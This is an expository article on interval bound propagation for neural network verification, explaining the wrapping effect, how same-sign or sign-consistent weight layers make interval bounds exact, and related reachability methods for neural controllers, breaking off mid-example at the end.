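# Same-sign weight constraints for tighter interval bounds in neural network verification

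## How are a network's outputs bounded with intervals, and why are the bounds loose?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about a trained network for every input in a set, instead of checking a sample of inputs. Interval bound propagation (IBP), one of the least compute-intensive methods, calculates a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, from the bounds of the previous layer. The final bounds enclose every output the network can produce for those inputs, but they are often far too wide to prove anything. In 2022, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues proposed in *T4V* to reduce the width by pushing the weights within each layer towards a single sign during training.

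### The network and the property to prove

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output vector by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. In the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values and sets negative values to zero. A neuron is active on a given input if its value before the ReLU is positive, and inactive otherwise. In a classifier, the last layer, which usually has no ReLU, produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

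Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so researchers verify narrower properties. The most studied is robustness. If every pixel of an image $x_0$ can change by at most $\epsilon$, the resulting images fill a box with centre $x_0$ and radius $\epsilon$. The network is robust at $x_0$ if it assigns the same class to every image in the box.

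The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If the margin against every rival stays positive over the whole box, no allowed change to the image can alter the prediction. So the verifier must compute each margin's smallest value over the box.

A search for misclassified inputs can miss ones that exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, using a handwritten eight with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and pixel values from 0 to 1. A standard gradient-based attack, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, found no misclassified image in the box. An exhaustive search found one, which the network labelled a two.

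### Why not compute the minimum exactly?

For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, a ReLU network is a linear function, and a linear program (the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, for which fast algorithms exist) finds its minimum. But with $n$ ReLUs, a solver may have to check $2^n$ patterns, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that solvers which enumerate the cases suffer from this growth in practice.

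Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that a solution can be checked quickly but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in that proof and repaired them. The easier half of the proof is showing that a solution can be checked quickly. If an input violates the property, a list of the neurons active at that input is enough for a linear program to confirm that a violation exists.

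The hardness half of the proof translates 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of satisfying many three-term logical clauses at once, into a question about a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input $x$ between 0 and 1. For each input, two ReLUs compute $|x - \tfrac12|$, which reaches $\tfrac12$ only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. One more ReLU per clause subtracts from the output whenever its clause fails. With $n$ variables, the output can therefore reach $n/2$ only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

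This network has one hidden layer and one output, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is also hard for deeper networks, even when their weights and biases are limited to three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

A verifier can prove some properties without computing the exact minimum. The exact range is the smallest box that contains every output the network can produce on the input box. Any larger box around it is an over-approximation, and the amount by which a computed bound exceeds the exact range is the over-approximation error. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) state in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* that if the larger box contains no unsafe output, neither does the set of outputs inside it.

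A loose lower bound on the margin never certifies a fragile network, but it can fail to certify a robust one, in which case the result is "unknown". How often this happens depends on tightness, the width of the exact range divided by the width of the IBP bounds. Tightness is 1 when the IBP bounds are exact and near 0 when they are too wide to be useful.

### The rules of interval bound propagation

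Describe the box that enters a layer by its centre $c$ and its radius $r$, both vectors. The layer's linear part turns them into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The lower bounds are then $c' - r'$ and the upper bounds $c' + r'$.

The absolute values appear because the bounds must cover the worst case. If input $j$ can deviate from its centre by at most $r_j$, its contribution to a neuron with weight $w_j$ can deviate by at most $|w_j| r_j$. The neuron reaches its maximum when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end. Summing these maximum deviations for each neuron gives $|W|r$. The biases shift the box but do not change its size.

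The ReLU is even simpler to handle because it never decreases. IBP applies it to both endpoints, turning $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, even though the bounds cover infinitely many inputs.

Here is a small case to work by hand. Let $x_1$ range over $[1,3]$ and $x_2$ over $[0,2]$, so that $c = (2,1)$ and $r = (1,1)$. The hidden layer has two neurons and no biases:

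$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2).$$

The centre maps to $(3, 1)$ and the radius to $(2, 2)$, which gives $[1,5]$ and $[-1,3]$ before the ReLU, and $[1,5]$ and $[0,3]$ after it. These intervals are exact because each neuron takes every value in its interval.

Suppose the correct class has score $h_1 + 1$ and the only other class has score $h_2$. The margin is $h_1 - h_2 + 1$, and IBP bounds it below by $1 - 3 + 1 = -1$ and above by $5 - 0 + 1 = 6$. The true margin lies between 1 and 5, so the network is robust on the box, but IBP cannot prove this because its lower bound is negative. The tightness is $4/7$, or about 0.57.

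### Where the error comes from

A margin of $-1$ requires $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 3$ on the same input. But $h_1$ equals 1 only at $(1, 0)$, and $h_2$ equals 3 only at $(3, 0)$. The margin is 1 at both points. Along the edge between them, increasing $x_1$ raises both neurons by the same amount, so their difference stays the same.

IBP cannot use that cancellation. After the first layer, it keeps only a box, which is one interval per neuron, and discards how the neurons vary together. It then bounds the next layer as if $h_1$ and $h_2$ could vary independently, so it adds contributions that actually cancel out.

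The bounds become wider than necessary when a linear layer combines neurons that depend on the same inputs. Lin and colleagues note that the ReLU adds no error of its own and sometimes removes some, since it maps all negative values to zero.

The problem is easy to avoid in the last layer. Suppose a hidden neuron $h$ ranges over $[1,5]$, the correct class scores $3h$, and a rival class scores $2h$. Bounding the two scores separately gives a worst-case margin of $3 - 10 = -7$. Subtracting first leaves a margin of $h$, which is at least 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore combine the last linear layer with this subtraction before computing bounds. The same approach does not extend to earlier layers, because the ReLUs between them prevent the verifier from multiplying the weight matrices together.

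### The rotation example and the wrapping effect

Lin and colleagues show how the error builds up over many steps with an example from the theory of dynamical systems. A point in the plane turns by 45 degrees at every step:

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 45^\circ & \sin 45^\circ \\ -\sin 45^\circ & \cos 45^\circ \end{pmatrix} x_k .$$

The starting points fill a small square around $(-1, 0)$ with radius $\epsilon$. Each step rotates the square without changing its size or shape, and after eight steps, a full turn, it is back where it began.

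The interval calculation moves the centre round the circle correctly but gets the radius wrong. Every entry of the rotation matrix has absolute value $1/\sqrt2$, so a radius of $\epsilon$ in both coordinates becomes $\epsilon/\sqrt2 + \epsilon/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2\,\epsilon$. Each further step multiplies the radius by $\sqrt2$ again.

| Step | Radius of the exact range | Radius computed by IBP | Tightness |
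|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| 1 | $1.41\,\epsilon$ | $1.41\,\epsilon$ | 1 |
| 2 | $\epsilon$ | $2\,\epsilon$ | 0.5 |
| 4 | $\epsilon$ | $4\,\epsilon$ | 0.25 |
| 8 | $\epsilon$ | $16\,\epsilon$ | 0.06 |

The first step adds no looseness by this measure, because a square standing on its corner needs a box $\sqrt2$ times as wide, and IBP computes exactly that box. The bound becomes loose at step two, when IBP rotates the whole box, including its four empty corners, and encloses the result in a new box. After eight steps the bound is 16 times too wide.

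Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* (Kühn, 1998) dates the first observations to the early 1960s, when interval methods were new, and uses the same 45-degree rotation to show the exponential growth. *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect* (Lohner, 2001) traces the name to work on differential equations, where researchers used intervals to enclose a solution as it moved forward in time.

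Kühn replaced boxes with zonotopes, shapes built by adding up line segments, which can tilt along with the set they enclose. The error then grows more slowly than exponentially, but each step takes more storage and computation.

The link to networks is a close analogy. Lin and colleagues treat the neurons of layer $k$ as the state $x_k$ of a system and the weight matrix as the rule that produces the next state. Trained weight matrices are seldom pure rotations, but like the rotation they mix positive and negative weights, so real contributions can cancel while their computed radii add.

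Actual rotations occur in practice. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, verify a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all the received symbols by the same unknown angle, but a plain interval encoding gives each coordinate an independent interval. Le and colleagues instead add the shared rotation to the network as an extra layer with two uncertain inputs. With an angle error of up to 10 degrees, this raised the number of cases certified as safe from 19 to 192 under the same training method.

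### How verifiers use intervals now

Le and colleagues rank IBP as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods. It can work alone if the input box is small or if the verifier splits the box into pieces. Xiang and colleagues used splitting to verify a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers, which took 4,095 boxes and 21 seconds. IBP is also fast enough to run at every training step, as Gowal and colleagues do, so that the network adapts to the bounds. Tighter methods can also start from IBP's bounds. Le and colleagues describe a version of alpha-CROWN, a widely used bounding method, that first computes one interval per neuron with IBP.

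Those tighter methods use linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of keeping only its two endpoints. If the input interval $[l,u]$ of a ReLU lies on one side of zero, the function is already linear there. If it straddles zero, the upper line runs through $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, and the lower line is $\alpha z$ for some slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Methods of the CROWN family start at the margin and substitute these lines backwards, layer by layer, until the bound is a linear function of the input alone. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, attribute the gain over IBP to the dependencies between neurons, which the substitution preserves. In the small network above, $h_1$ is always $x_1 + x_2$, and $h_2$ is at most $\tfrac34(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$. The margin is therefore at least $\tfrac14 x_1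 + \tfrac74 x_2 + \tfrac14$, which is never less than 0.5 on the box. This bound is below the true minimum of 1, but it is positive, so the proof succeeds.

If the bounds remain inconclusive, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts, bounds each part separately, and keeps splitting any part whose bounds are still inconclusive. It can split either the input box or a ReLU's two cases. In the small network, cutting the range of $x_1$ into four slices raises the IBP bound from $-1$ to 0.5 in every slice, so intervals alone suffice. Splitting the ReLU $h_2$ also works, since the margin is $x_1 + x_2 + 1$, at least 2, when $h_2$ is inactive and $2x_2 + 1$, at least 1, when it is active. Splitting the input box suits problems with few inputs, such as the control systems that Li and colleagues treat, where a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at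 once. For a 784-pixel image, halving the range of every pixel once would already produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN typically starts with an attack that looks for a counterexample. If the attack fails, the tool runs a single bounding pass and finally branch and bound, under a time limit. Neurify and Fast-and-Complete, the tools that Lin and colleagues had in mind, combine intervals with linear programs and split ReLUs when a linear program returns a false counterexample. Each split can double the remaining work. A ReLU needs no split if its input interval lies entirely on one side of zero, which is more likely when the interval is narrow. Same-sign layers, whose weights are all at least zero or all at most zero, are meant to reduce splitting by narrowing the intervals before the slow part of the search begins.

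## Why do weights of one sign stop the error from growing?

IBP overestimates because it adds the sizes of contributions that partly cancel in the network. If all the weights in each layer share a sign, no contributions cancel, and adding their sizes gives the correct total. Lin and colleagues prove this for chains of linear layers, and a short argument about the corners of the input box extends the result to networks with ReLUs.

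### The theorem for linear layers

Take weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_M$ with no ReLUs between them, and an input box $[x]$. One way to bound the output is to multiply the matrices into a single matrix $A = A_M \cdots A_1$ and apply interval arithmetic once. IBP instead applies interval arithmetic after every multiplication. Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues states that both calculations give the same box if every $A_i$ is a same-sign matrix:

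$$A[x] = A_M[\cdots [A_2[A_1[x]]] \cdots].$$

Here $A[x]$ means the smallest box around the image of $[x]$. Interval arithmetic is exact for a single linear layer, so the left-hand side is the exact range. Under the theorem's condition, IBP also computes this range.

The proof is by induction on the number of matrices, and the case of one matrix is trivial. Suppose the claim holds for the first $k$ matrices, whose product is $B$, and let the input box have lower corner $a$ and upper corner $b$. If $B$ and $A_{k+1}$ are both non-negative, larger inputs never give smaller outputs, so the first $k$ layers give the box $[Ba, Bb]$ and the next layer gives $[A_{k+1}Ba,\; A_{k+1}Bb]$. Multiplying the matrices first gives the same box, because $A_{k+1}B$ is also non-negative. A non-positive matrix is a non-negative one times $-1$. That factor only reflects the box through the origin, and reflecting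 before or after the next multiplication gives the same result.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express the comparison through the radii. For two layers and an input radius $r$,

$$\text{exact radius} = |W_2 W_1|\, r, \qquad \text{IBP radius} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\, r.$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $W_2W_1$ is a sum with one term for each hidden neuron $k$ through which input $j$ can affect output $i$. The formulas differ only in that the exact radius uses the absolute value of this sum, while IBP uses the sum of the terms' absolute values. If the positive terms add up to $P$ and the negative ones to $-N$, the exact radius uses $|P - N|$ and IBP uses $P + N$, which is larger by twice the smaller of $P$ and $N$.

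In same-sign layers, all the terms have the same sign, so either $P$ or $N$ is zero and $|W_2W_1| = |W_2||W_1|$. Some mixed-sign patterns also satisfy this equality. The formula also supports Lin and colleagues' looser claim that it helps if most weights in a layer share a sign. The theorem does not cover that case, but the gap shrinks steadily as the terms of the minority sign get smaller.

### From linear layers to ReLU networks

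In a real network, ReLUs separate the weight matrices. They add no error of their own, but proving that the final bounds are exact also requires showing that a same-sign network is monotonic in each input.

Raising any input to a layer with non-negative weights raises each of its neurons or leaves it unchanged. If the weights are non-positive, each neuron falls or stays the same. A ReLU never reverses the direction of a change. So raising the network's inputs can only move the neurons in any one layer in the same direction, up after an even number of non-positive layers or down after an odd number. Every neuron in the layer therefore reaches one extreme at the lower corner of the input box, where all inputs are at their minimum, and the other extreme at the upper corner.

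IBP computes exactly these values. Suppose the interval endpoints in some layer are the neurons' true values at the two corners. To compute the next lower bound, IBP combines all the lower endpoints if the weights are non-negative, or all the upper endpoints if they are non-positive. In either case the endpoints all belong to the same input, so the bound is a value that the network actually takes at that input. Applying the ReLU to both endpoints preserves this property, so it holds through the whole network.

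IBP assumes that all neurons in a layer can reach their extremes simultaneously. This assumption causes its error in other networks, but it is true in same-sign networks, which Mao and colleagues call propagation invariant because their IBP bounds equal the exact range on every input box.

The argument still works if a ReLU switches on somewhere inside the box. Let $x_1$ range over $[1,3]$ and $x_2$ over $[0,2]$, and take

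$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + 2x_2 - 4), \qquad y = 3 - h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The first layer has only positive weights and the second only negative ones. IBP gives $[1,5]$ for $h_1$. The input to the second ReLU lies in $[-3,3]$, so $h_2$ lies in $[0,3]$, and $y$ lies between $3 - 5 - 6 = -8$ and $3 - 1 - 0 = 2$. The network reaches both bounds, $2$ at the lower corner $(1,0)$ and $-8$ at the upper corner $(3,2)$.

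Two ordinary evaluations of the network can therefore replace the interval calculation. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) uses this shortcut for networks in which every linear layer multiplies by $|W|$ instead of $W$. The shortcut takes as much computation as a single evaluation, up to a constant factor. Zonotopes take more, by a further factor that grows with the number of neurons. The shortcut works for any activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU or the S-shaped sigmoid.

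*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) gives a more general rule that shows how the bounds loosen when a function can both rise and fall. For each output, the method evaluates the function at two opposite corners of the input box, then widens the interval between those values for each input whose slope can be either positive or negative. For example, if a function of one input on $[0,1]$ has a slope between $-0.2$ and $1$, the bounds are $f(0) - 0.2$ and $f(1) + 0.2$, which allow for stretches where the function falls. In a same-sign network no slope changes sign, so the rule doesn't widen the interval.

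If the intervals at the hidden neurons are exact, a verifier also never has to split a ReLU just because its bounds are loose. It may still have to split ReLUs that are active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others.

### What happens to the width

The theorem removes the gap between the IBP bounds and the exact range, but it does not make either of them narrow. An example by Lin and colleagues makes this easy to see. Two inputs each range over $[-0.01, 0.01]$, and two hidden neurons without ReLUs compute

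$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = 3x_1 + 3x_2.$$

The output is $5h_1 - 3h_2$, which simplifies to $-4(x_1 + x_2)$, so its exact range is $\pm 0.08$. IBP computes $\pm 0.02$ for $h_1$ and $\pm 0.06$ for $h_2$, then adds $5 \times 0.02$ and $3 \times 0.06$ to get $\pm 0.28$.

Changing only the two output weights gives the following results.

| Output weights | Output as a function of the inputs | Exact range | IBP bounds | Tightness |
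|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, -3)$ | $-4(x_1+x_2)$ | $\pm 0.08$ | $\pm 0.28$ | 0.29 |
| $(5, -0.3)$ | $4.1(x_1+x_2)$ | $\pm 0.082$ | $\pm 0.118$ | 0.69 |
| $(5, 0)$ | $5(x_1+x_2)$ | $\pm 0.10$ | $\pm 0.10$ | 1 |
| $(5, 3)$ | $14(x_1+x_2)$ | $\pm 0.28$ | $\pm 0.28$ | 1 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | $-4(x_1+x_2)$ | $\pm 0.08$ | $\pm 0.08$ | 1 |

Flipping $-3$ to $3$ raises the tightness from 0.29 to 1 because the exact range grows to fill the IBP bounds, which do not change. In a linear network, flipping a weight's sign never changes the IBP radius, which depends only on the sizes of the weights. The new network is 3.5 times as sensitive to its inputs. The old network kept its output within $\pm 0.1$, though IBP could not prove it, and the new network does not.

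Replacing $-3$ by $0$ narrows the bounds from $\pm 0.28$ to $\pm 0.10$ because it makes a weight smaller in magnitude. A penalty on negative weights pushes them toward $0$, and the row with $-0.3$ is an intermediate step. But the exact range widens slightly, from $\pm 0.08$ to $\pm 0.10$, because the negative weight had been cancelling part of the first neuron's effect. Such cancellation is one way a network can be insensitive to small changes in its input.

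The last row computes the same function as the first, but its bounds are exact, so the looseness in the first row came from the weights and not from the function. The function can be rewritten with same-sign weights because it decreases as either input increases. A function such as $x_1 - x_2$, which increases with one input and decreases with the other, has no same-sign version.

With ReLUs, flipping a weight's sign can also change the interval's width, because it moves the interval's centre, which determines how much the ReLU cuts off.

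Over many layers the stakes are higher. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studies a digital filter that computes each value from the two before it:

$$x_n = 1.8\,x_{n-1} - 0.9\,x_{n-2} + \text{a small input}.$$

The true values settle near 14. The interval around them starts with a width of 0.1, reaches 117 at step 10 and exceeds $10^{33}$ by step 100. The long-run growth factor of a repeated matrix is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The filter's matrix has a spectral radius of about 0.95, so actual deviations die out. Removing the minus sign raises the spectral radius to about 2.21, and in the long run the interval width grows by about this factor at each step.

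Changing $-0.9$ to $0.9$ in the filter would make the intervals exact at every step. It would also make the real deviations grow by a factor of about 2.21 per step, as the intervals do. A deep same-sign network likewise needs small weights, because no cancellation limits the growth of its signals.

### Exact scores do not give an exact margin

The subtraction that turns two scores into a margin brings mixed signs back, even if every layer of the network is same-sign.

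Take a single input $x \ge 0$ and two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, x) = x$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x - 1.5)$. The correct class has score $h_1$, and its rival has score $0.5h_1 + h_2 + 0.5$. All weights are non-negative. On the interval $[1.2, 1.8]$, IBP gives $[1.2, 1.8]$ for the correct class and $[1.1, 1.7]$ for the rival, and both intervals are exact. The margin is

$$m = 0.5\,h_1 - h_2 - 0.5.$$

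The true margin equals 0.1 at both ends of the interval and rises to 0.25 at $x = 1.5$, so the network is robust. Subtracting the two score intervals, however, only bounds the margin between $1.2 - 1.7 = -0.5$ and $1.8 - 1.1 = 0.7$.

Merging the subtraction into the last layer, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues do in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), narrows the interval to between $-0.2$ and $0.4$, but the lower bound is still negative. That bound combines the value of $h_1$ at $x = 1.2$ with the value of $h_2$ at $x = 1.8$, and no single input produces both.

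Mao and colleagues prove that a classifier is robust on a box exactly when the exact range of every score difference lies on the correct side of zero. Exact ranges for the separate scores are not enough. Part of the benefit survives, though, because the hidden neurons still have exact bounds and the error enters only once, at the final subtraction. Suppose the hidden neurons rise with the inputs, and let $d_j$ be the weight of hidden neuron $j$ in the merged margin. Then the IBP lower bound is

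$$m(\text{lower corner}) \;-\; \sum_{d_j < 0} |d_j| \,\bigl(h_j(\text{upper corner}) - h_j(\text{lower corner})\bigr).$$

In the example, this is $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$. The error never exceeds the sum, which measures how much the neurons that favour the rival can rise across the box.

The sum would be zero if the correct class had a larger weight than the rival on every hidden neuron. If one class in every pair had the larger weight on every hidden neuron, the classes would form a fixed ranking. Brightening a pixel could then never favour a lower-ranked digit over a higher-ranked one, which would be unsuitable for recognising handwriting.

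A better remedy is to pass the exact hidden intervals to a tighter method. The input to the second ReLU ranges over $[-0.3, 0.3]$, so the upper line of a linear relaxation gives $h_2 \le 0.5x - 0.6$. Substituting this into the margin gives $m \ge 0.1$, which is the true minimum. If looser layers had produced the interval $[-0.6, 0.6]$ instead, the line would be $0.5x - 0.45$, the bound would be $-0.05$, and the proof would fail. Fast-and-Complete, which Lin and colleagues use in their experiments, can therefore benefit from same-sign layers even where IBP alone cannot certify the margin.

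### Error terms in neural controllers

Lin and colleagues suggest that same-sign weights could also be used in control, although their experiments cover only image classifiers. A neural controller reads the state of a physical system (the plant) and sets the plant's control input. The plant's next state becomes the controller's next input, so the two form a closed loop. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach from a given set of starting states.

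One method describes the network by Taylor models. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial $p$ and an interval $I$, called the remainder, such that the true value at every $x$ lies in $p(x) + I$. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0*, pass Taylor models through the network neuron by neuron. If a neuron has weights $w_1, w_2$ and bias $b$, its linear part turns the models $(p_1, I_1)$ and $(p_2, I_2)$ into

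$$(w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + b,\;\; w_1I_1 + w_2I_2).$$

The polynomials are formulas in the original inputs, so their terms can cancel. The remainders are plain intervals, and their radii add up to $|w_1|r_1 + |w_2|r_2$. If the ranges of $\pm 0.01$ in the table above were approximation errors instead of inputs, output weights of $(5,-3)$ would give a remainder of $\pm 0.28$, although $\pm 0.08$ would suffice. By Theorem 1, same-sign layers prevent this overcounting.

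Weights of one sign do not prevent the other errors. At each sigmoid, the calculation multiplies the incoming remainder by an interval that encloses the polynomial, then adds a new error because the polynomial only approximates the sigmoid. Ivanov and colleagues identify this interval as a major source of error growth and reduce it by rotating the coordinates. If the remainder becomes a large part of the model, the method is little better than ordinary interval analysis.

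*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) also avoids the overcounting, but without restricting the weights. It stores each remainder together with the product of the matrices it has passed through and evaluates the result once at the end, rather than converting the remainder into a new interval at every layer. The radius therefore depends on $|W_2W_1|$ instead of $|W_2||W_1|$, but computing time grows with the square of the number of layers.

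Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller of three hidden layers with 64 neurons each. In one setting, storing the remainders this way made the error interval of one state variable eight times narrower after 50 control steps. The run also took 251 seconds instead of 273, because the tighter bounds left a smaller set of states to explore. With a larger starting set and simpler polynomials, the verifier completed the 50 steps only when it stored the remainders. The network's weights were unconstrained. The results suggest how much overcounting same-sign layers might remove, but also that changing the verifier alone can remove it.

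### The closed loop can still mix signs

The computed range of a control loop can be loose even when the controller's range is exact. Let the state follow $x_{\text{next}} = x + 0.5u$ with the controller $u = -x$, and let $x$ start in $[-1, 1]$. The next state is $0.5x$, so its exact range is $\pm 0.5$. The controller is a same-sign network with a single weight, and its range of $\pm 1$ is exact. But adding the intervals for $x$ and $0.5u$ gives $\pm 1.5$, because the calculation does not account for $u$ depending on $x$. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, warn that directly combining a network verifier with a separate reachability tool can produce very loose results, and therefore analyse plant and controller together.

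Two opposite corners would again be enough if the closed loop were monotone. In a monotone system, a trajectory that starts higher in every coordinate, with inputs at least as high, stays at least as high forever. Angeli and Sontag, in *Monotone Control Systems*, extended this older notion to systems with inputs and outputs so that they could study feedback loops built from monotone parts. For a plant $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$, where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state, Jafarpour and colleagues state the condition as

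$$f_i(x, u) \le f_i(y, v) \quad \text{whenever } x \le y,\; x_i = y_i \text{ and } u \le v.$$

This condition means that raising the control input or any state variable other than $i$ never reduces the growth rate of variable $i$. If the plant meets the condition and the controller's output never falls when a state variable rises, the closed loop meets it too.

Many plants do not preserve the order of their states. Fingerhut and colleagues test their method on a system of tanks, which does, and on a pendulum, which does not. The controller can also break the order, because a controller that stabilises a plant usually lowers its output as the state rises. A same-sign network can do this with an odd number of non-positive layers.

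A same-sign controller on a monotone plant can still produce interval error. A frictionless cart with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, whose acceleration equals the control input $u$, is monotone because a higher velocity raises the position faster and a higher input raises the velocity faster. The same-sign controller $u = -x_1$ pushes the cart back towards the origin like a spring. Under this controller, a cart at rest at position 0 stays there. A cart at rest at position 1 starts ahead of it but immediately accelerates backwards, so a moment later it has the lower velocity and the two states are no longer ordered. Position and velocity follow exactly the rotation that Lin and colleagues use as their standard example of the wrapping effect, turning by 45 degrees every $\pi/4$ units of time.

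*Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) explains that reversing the sign of some coordinates can make certain systems order-preserving. According to a criterion in *Oscillations in I/O monotone systems under negative feedback*, a suitable choice of signs exists only if the system has no negative loops, meaning cycles of influence whose signs multiply to a negative number. The cart has a negative loop because velocity raises position and position lowers velocity through the controller, so reversing signs cannot make it order-preserving.

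The verifier can still obtain safe bounds by doubling the number of variables. Sontag shows in *A Remark on Monotone I/O Systems* that certain stability results for negative feedback around a monotone system follow from studying a monotone system of twice the size. Jafarpour and colleagues use a related doubling for neural controllers. One copy of the state is the lower bound and the other is the upper bound, so a single simulated trajectory of the doubled system bounds every possible trajectory of the original. But these bounds can be very loose. If the cart starts from a square box, the width of the computed box grows as $e^t$. After one full turn, which takes $2\pi$ units of time, the computed box is about 535 times as wide as the true set, which has returned to its original size.

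## Which other sign patterns give exact interval bounds?

Same-sign layers make IBP exact, but layers with weights of both signs can too, as long as every route from a given input to a given output has the same overall sign. Mao and colleagues, who cite the theorem of Lin and colleagues, asked whether exact bounds require non-negative weights because earlier research had found that such weights make networks less expressive and less accurate.

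### Paths from an input to an output

For $L$ linear layers and an input radius $r$, the two-layer formulas extend to

$$\text{exact radius} = |W_L \cdots W_1|\, r, \qquad \text{IBP radius} = |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\, r.$$

A path leads from one input to one output through one neuron in each hidden layer, and its value is the product of the weights along it. As with two layers, the values of paths between the same input and output can cancel in the exact radius, whereas IBP adds their absolute values.

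For two linear layers, Lemma 3.3 of Mao and colleagues gives the exact condition. The network is propagation invariant if and only if, for every output $i$ and input $j$, the path values

$$(W_2)_{ik}\,(W_1)_{kj}$$

are at least zero for all hidden neurons $k$, or at most zero for all of them. If some input-output pair breaks the condition, IBP overestimates that output on every box in which that input can vary. No other pair can compensate, because an entry of $|W_2||W_1|$ is never smaller than the corresponding entry of $|W_2W_1|$.

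In the earlier example with output weights $(5, -3)$, the bounds are loose because each input reaches the output by two paths with opposite signs, one with value $5$ and the other with value $-9$. Biologists also use the condition that all paths between each pair of nodes have the same sign, for networks in which substances activate or inhibit one another. *Leveraging network structure in nonlinear control* calls networks that meet this condition sign-consistent and notes that they behave monotonically.

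Zero weights make the condition easier to meet. If each hidden neuron depends on a single input and no two depend on the same one, only one path connects each input to each output. No two paths can cancel, so the second layer's weights can have any signs.

### How many signs are free?

The condition is strict when few weights are zero. Any two inputs and two outputs select a two-by-two block of the product matrix $P = W_2W_1$. By Theorem 3.4 of Mao and colleagues, the network is not propagation invariant if every hidden neuron has non-zero weights to these inputs and outputs and the product of the block's four entries is negative.

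To see why, suppose the network is propagation invariant and choose any hidden neuron $k$. Each entry of the block has the same sign as its path through $k$. Multiplying the four path values gives

$$\bigl[(W_2)_{ik}\,(W_2)_{i'k}\,(W_1)_{kj}\,(W_1)_{kj'}\bigr]^2,$$

because each of the four weights occurs twice. A square of non-zero numbers is positive, so the block must contain an even number of negative entries. The argument uses only one hidden neuron, so a single neuron connected to both inputs and both outputs is enough to impose the rule.

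Three signs in a block therefore determine the fourth. In a $d \times d$ product matrix without zeros, the signs of the first row and first column determine all the others:

$$\operatorname{sign}(P_{ij}) = \operatorname{sign}(P_{11})\,\operatorname{sign}(P_{1j})\,\operatorname{sign}(P_{i1}).$$

Only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 with ten inputs and ten outputs. Any two rows of $P$ have either the same signs everywhere or opposite signs everywhere. So if two outputs both rise with one input, they must either both rise or both fall with each of the other inputs.

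Mao and colleagues have also written their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

### A label for every neuron

If no weight is zero, the path condition has a simpler form. Give every neuron, including the inputs and outputs, a label of plus or minus. A linear network is propagation invariant exactly when some choice of labels satisfies this rule:

$$\text{sign of a weight} = \text{product of the labels at its two ends}.$$

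Weights between neurons with equal labels are then positive, and weights between neurons with different labels are negative.

The rule is sufficient because each hidden label occurs twice along a path and cancels. The path's sign therefore depends only on the labels of its input and output, so all paths between the same input and output have the same sign.

To show that the rule is also necessary for two layers, we construct the labels from the weights. We label the first output plus and give each hidden neuron the sign of its weight to that output. We give each input the sign of its paths to that output, which all agree by Lemma 3.3. All first-layer weights and all weights into the first output then follow the rule. Lemma 3.3 implies that the weights into any other output either match all the hidden labels or oppose all of them, so we label that output plus if they match and minus if they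 oppose. The same construction works for deeper networks, because two conflicting paths between any two neurons would extend to two conflicting paths between an input and an output.

Consider a network whose layers both mix signs:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

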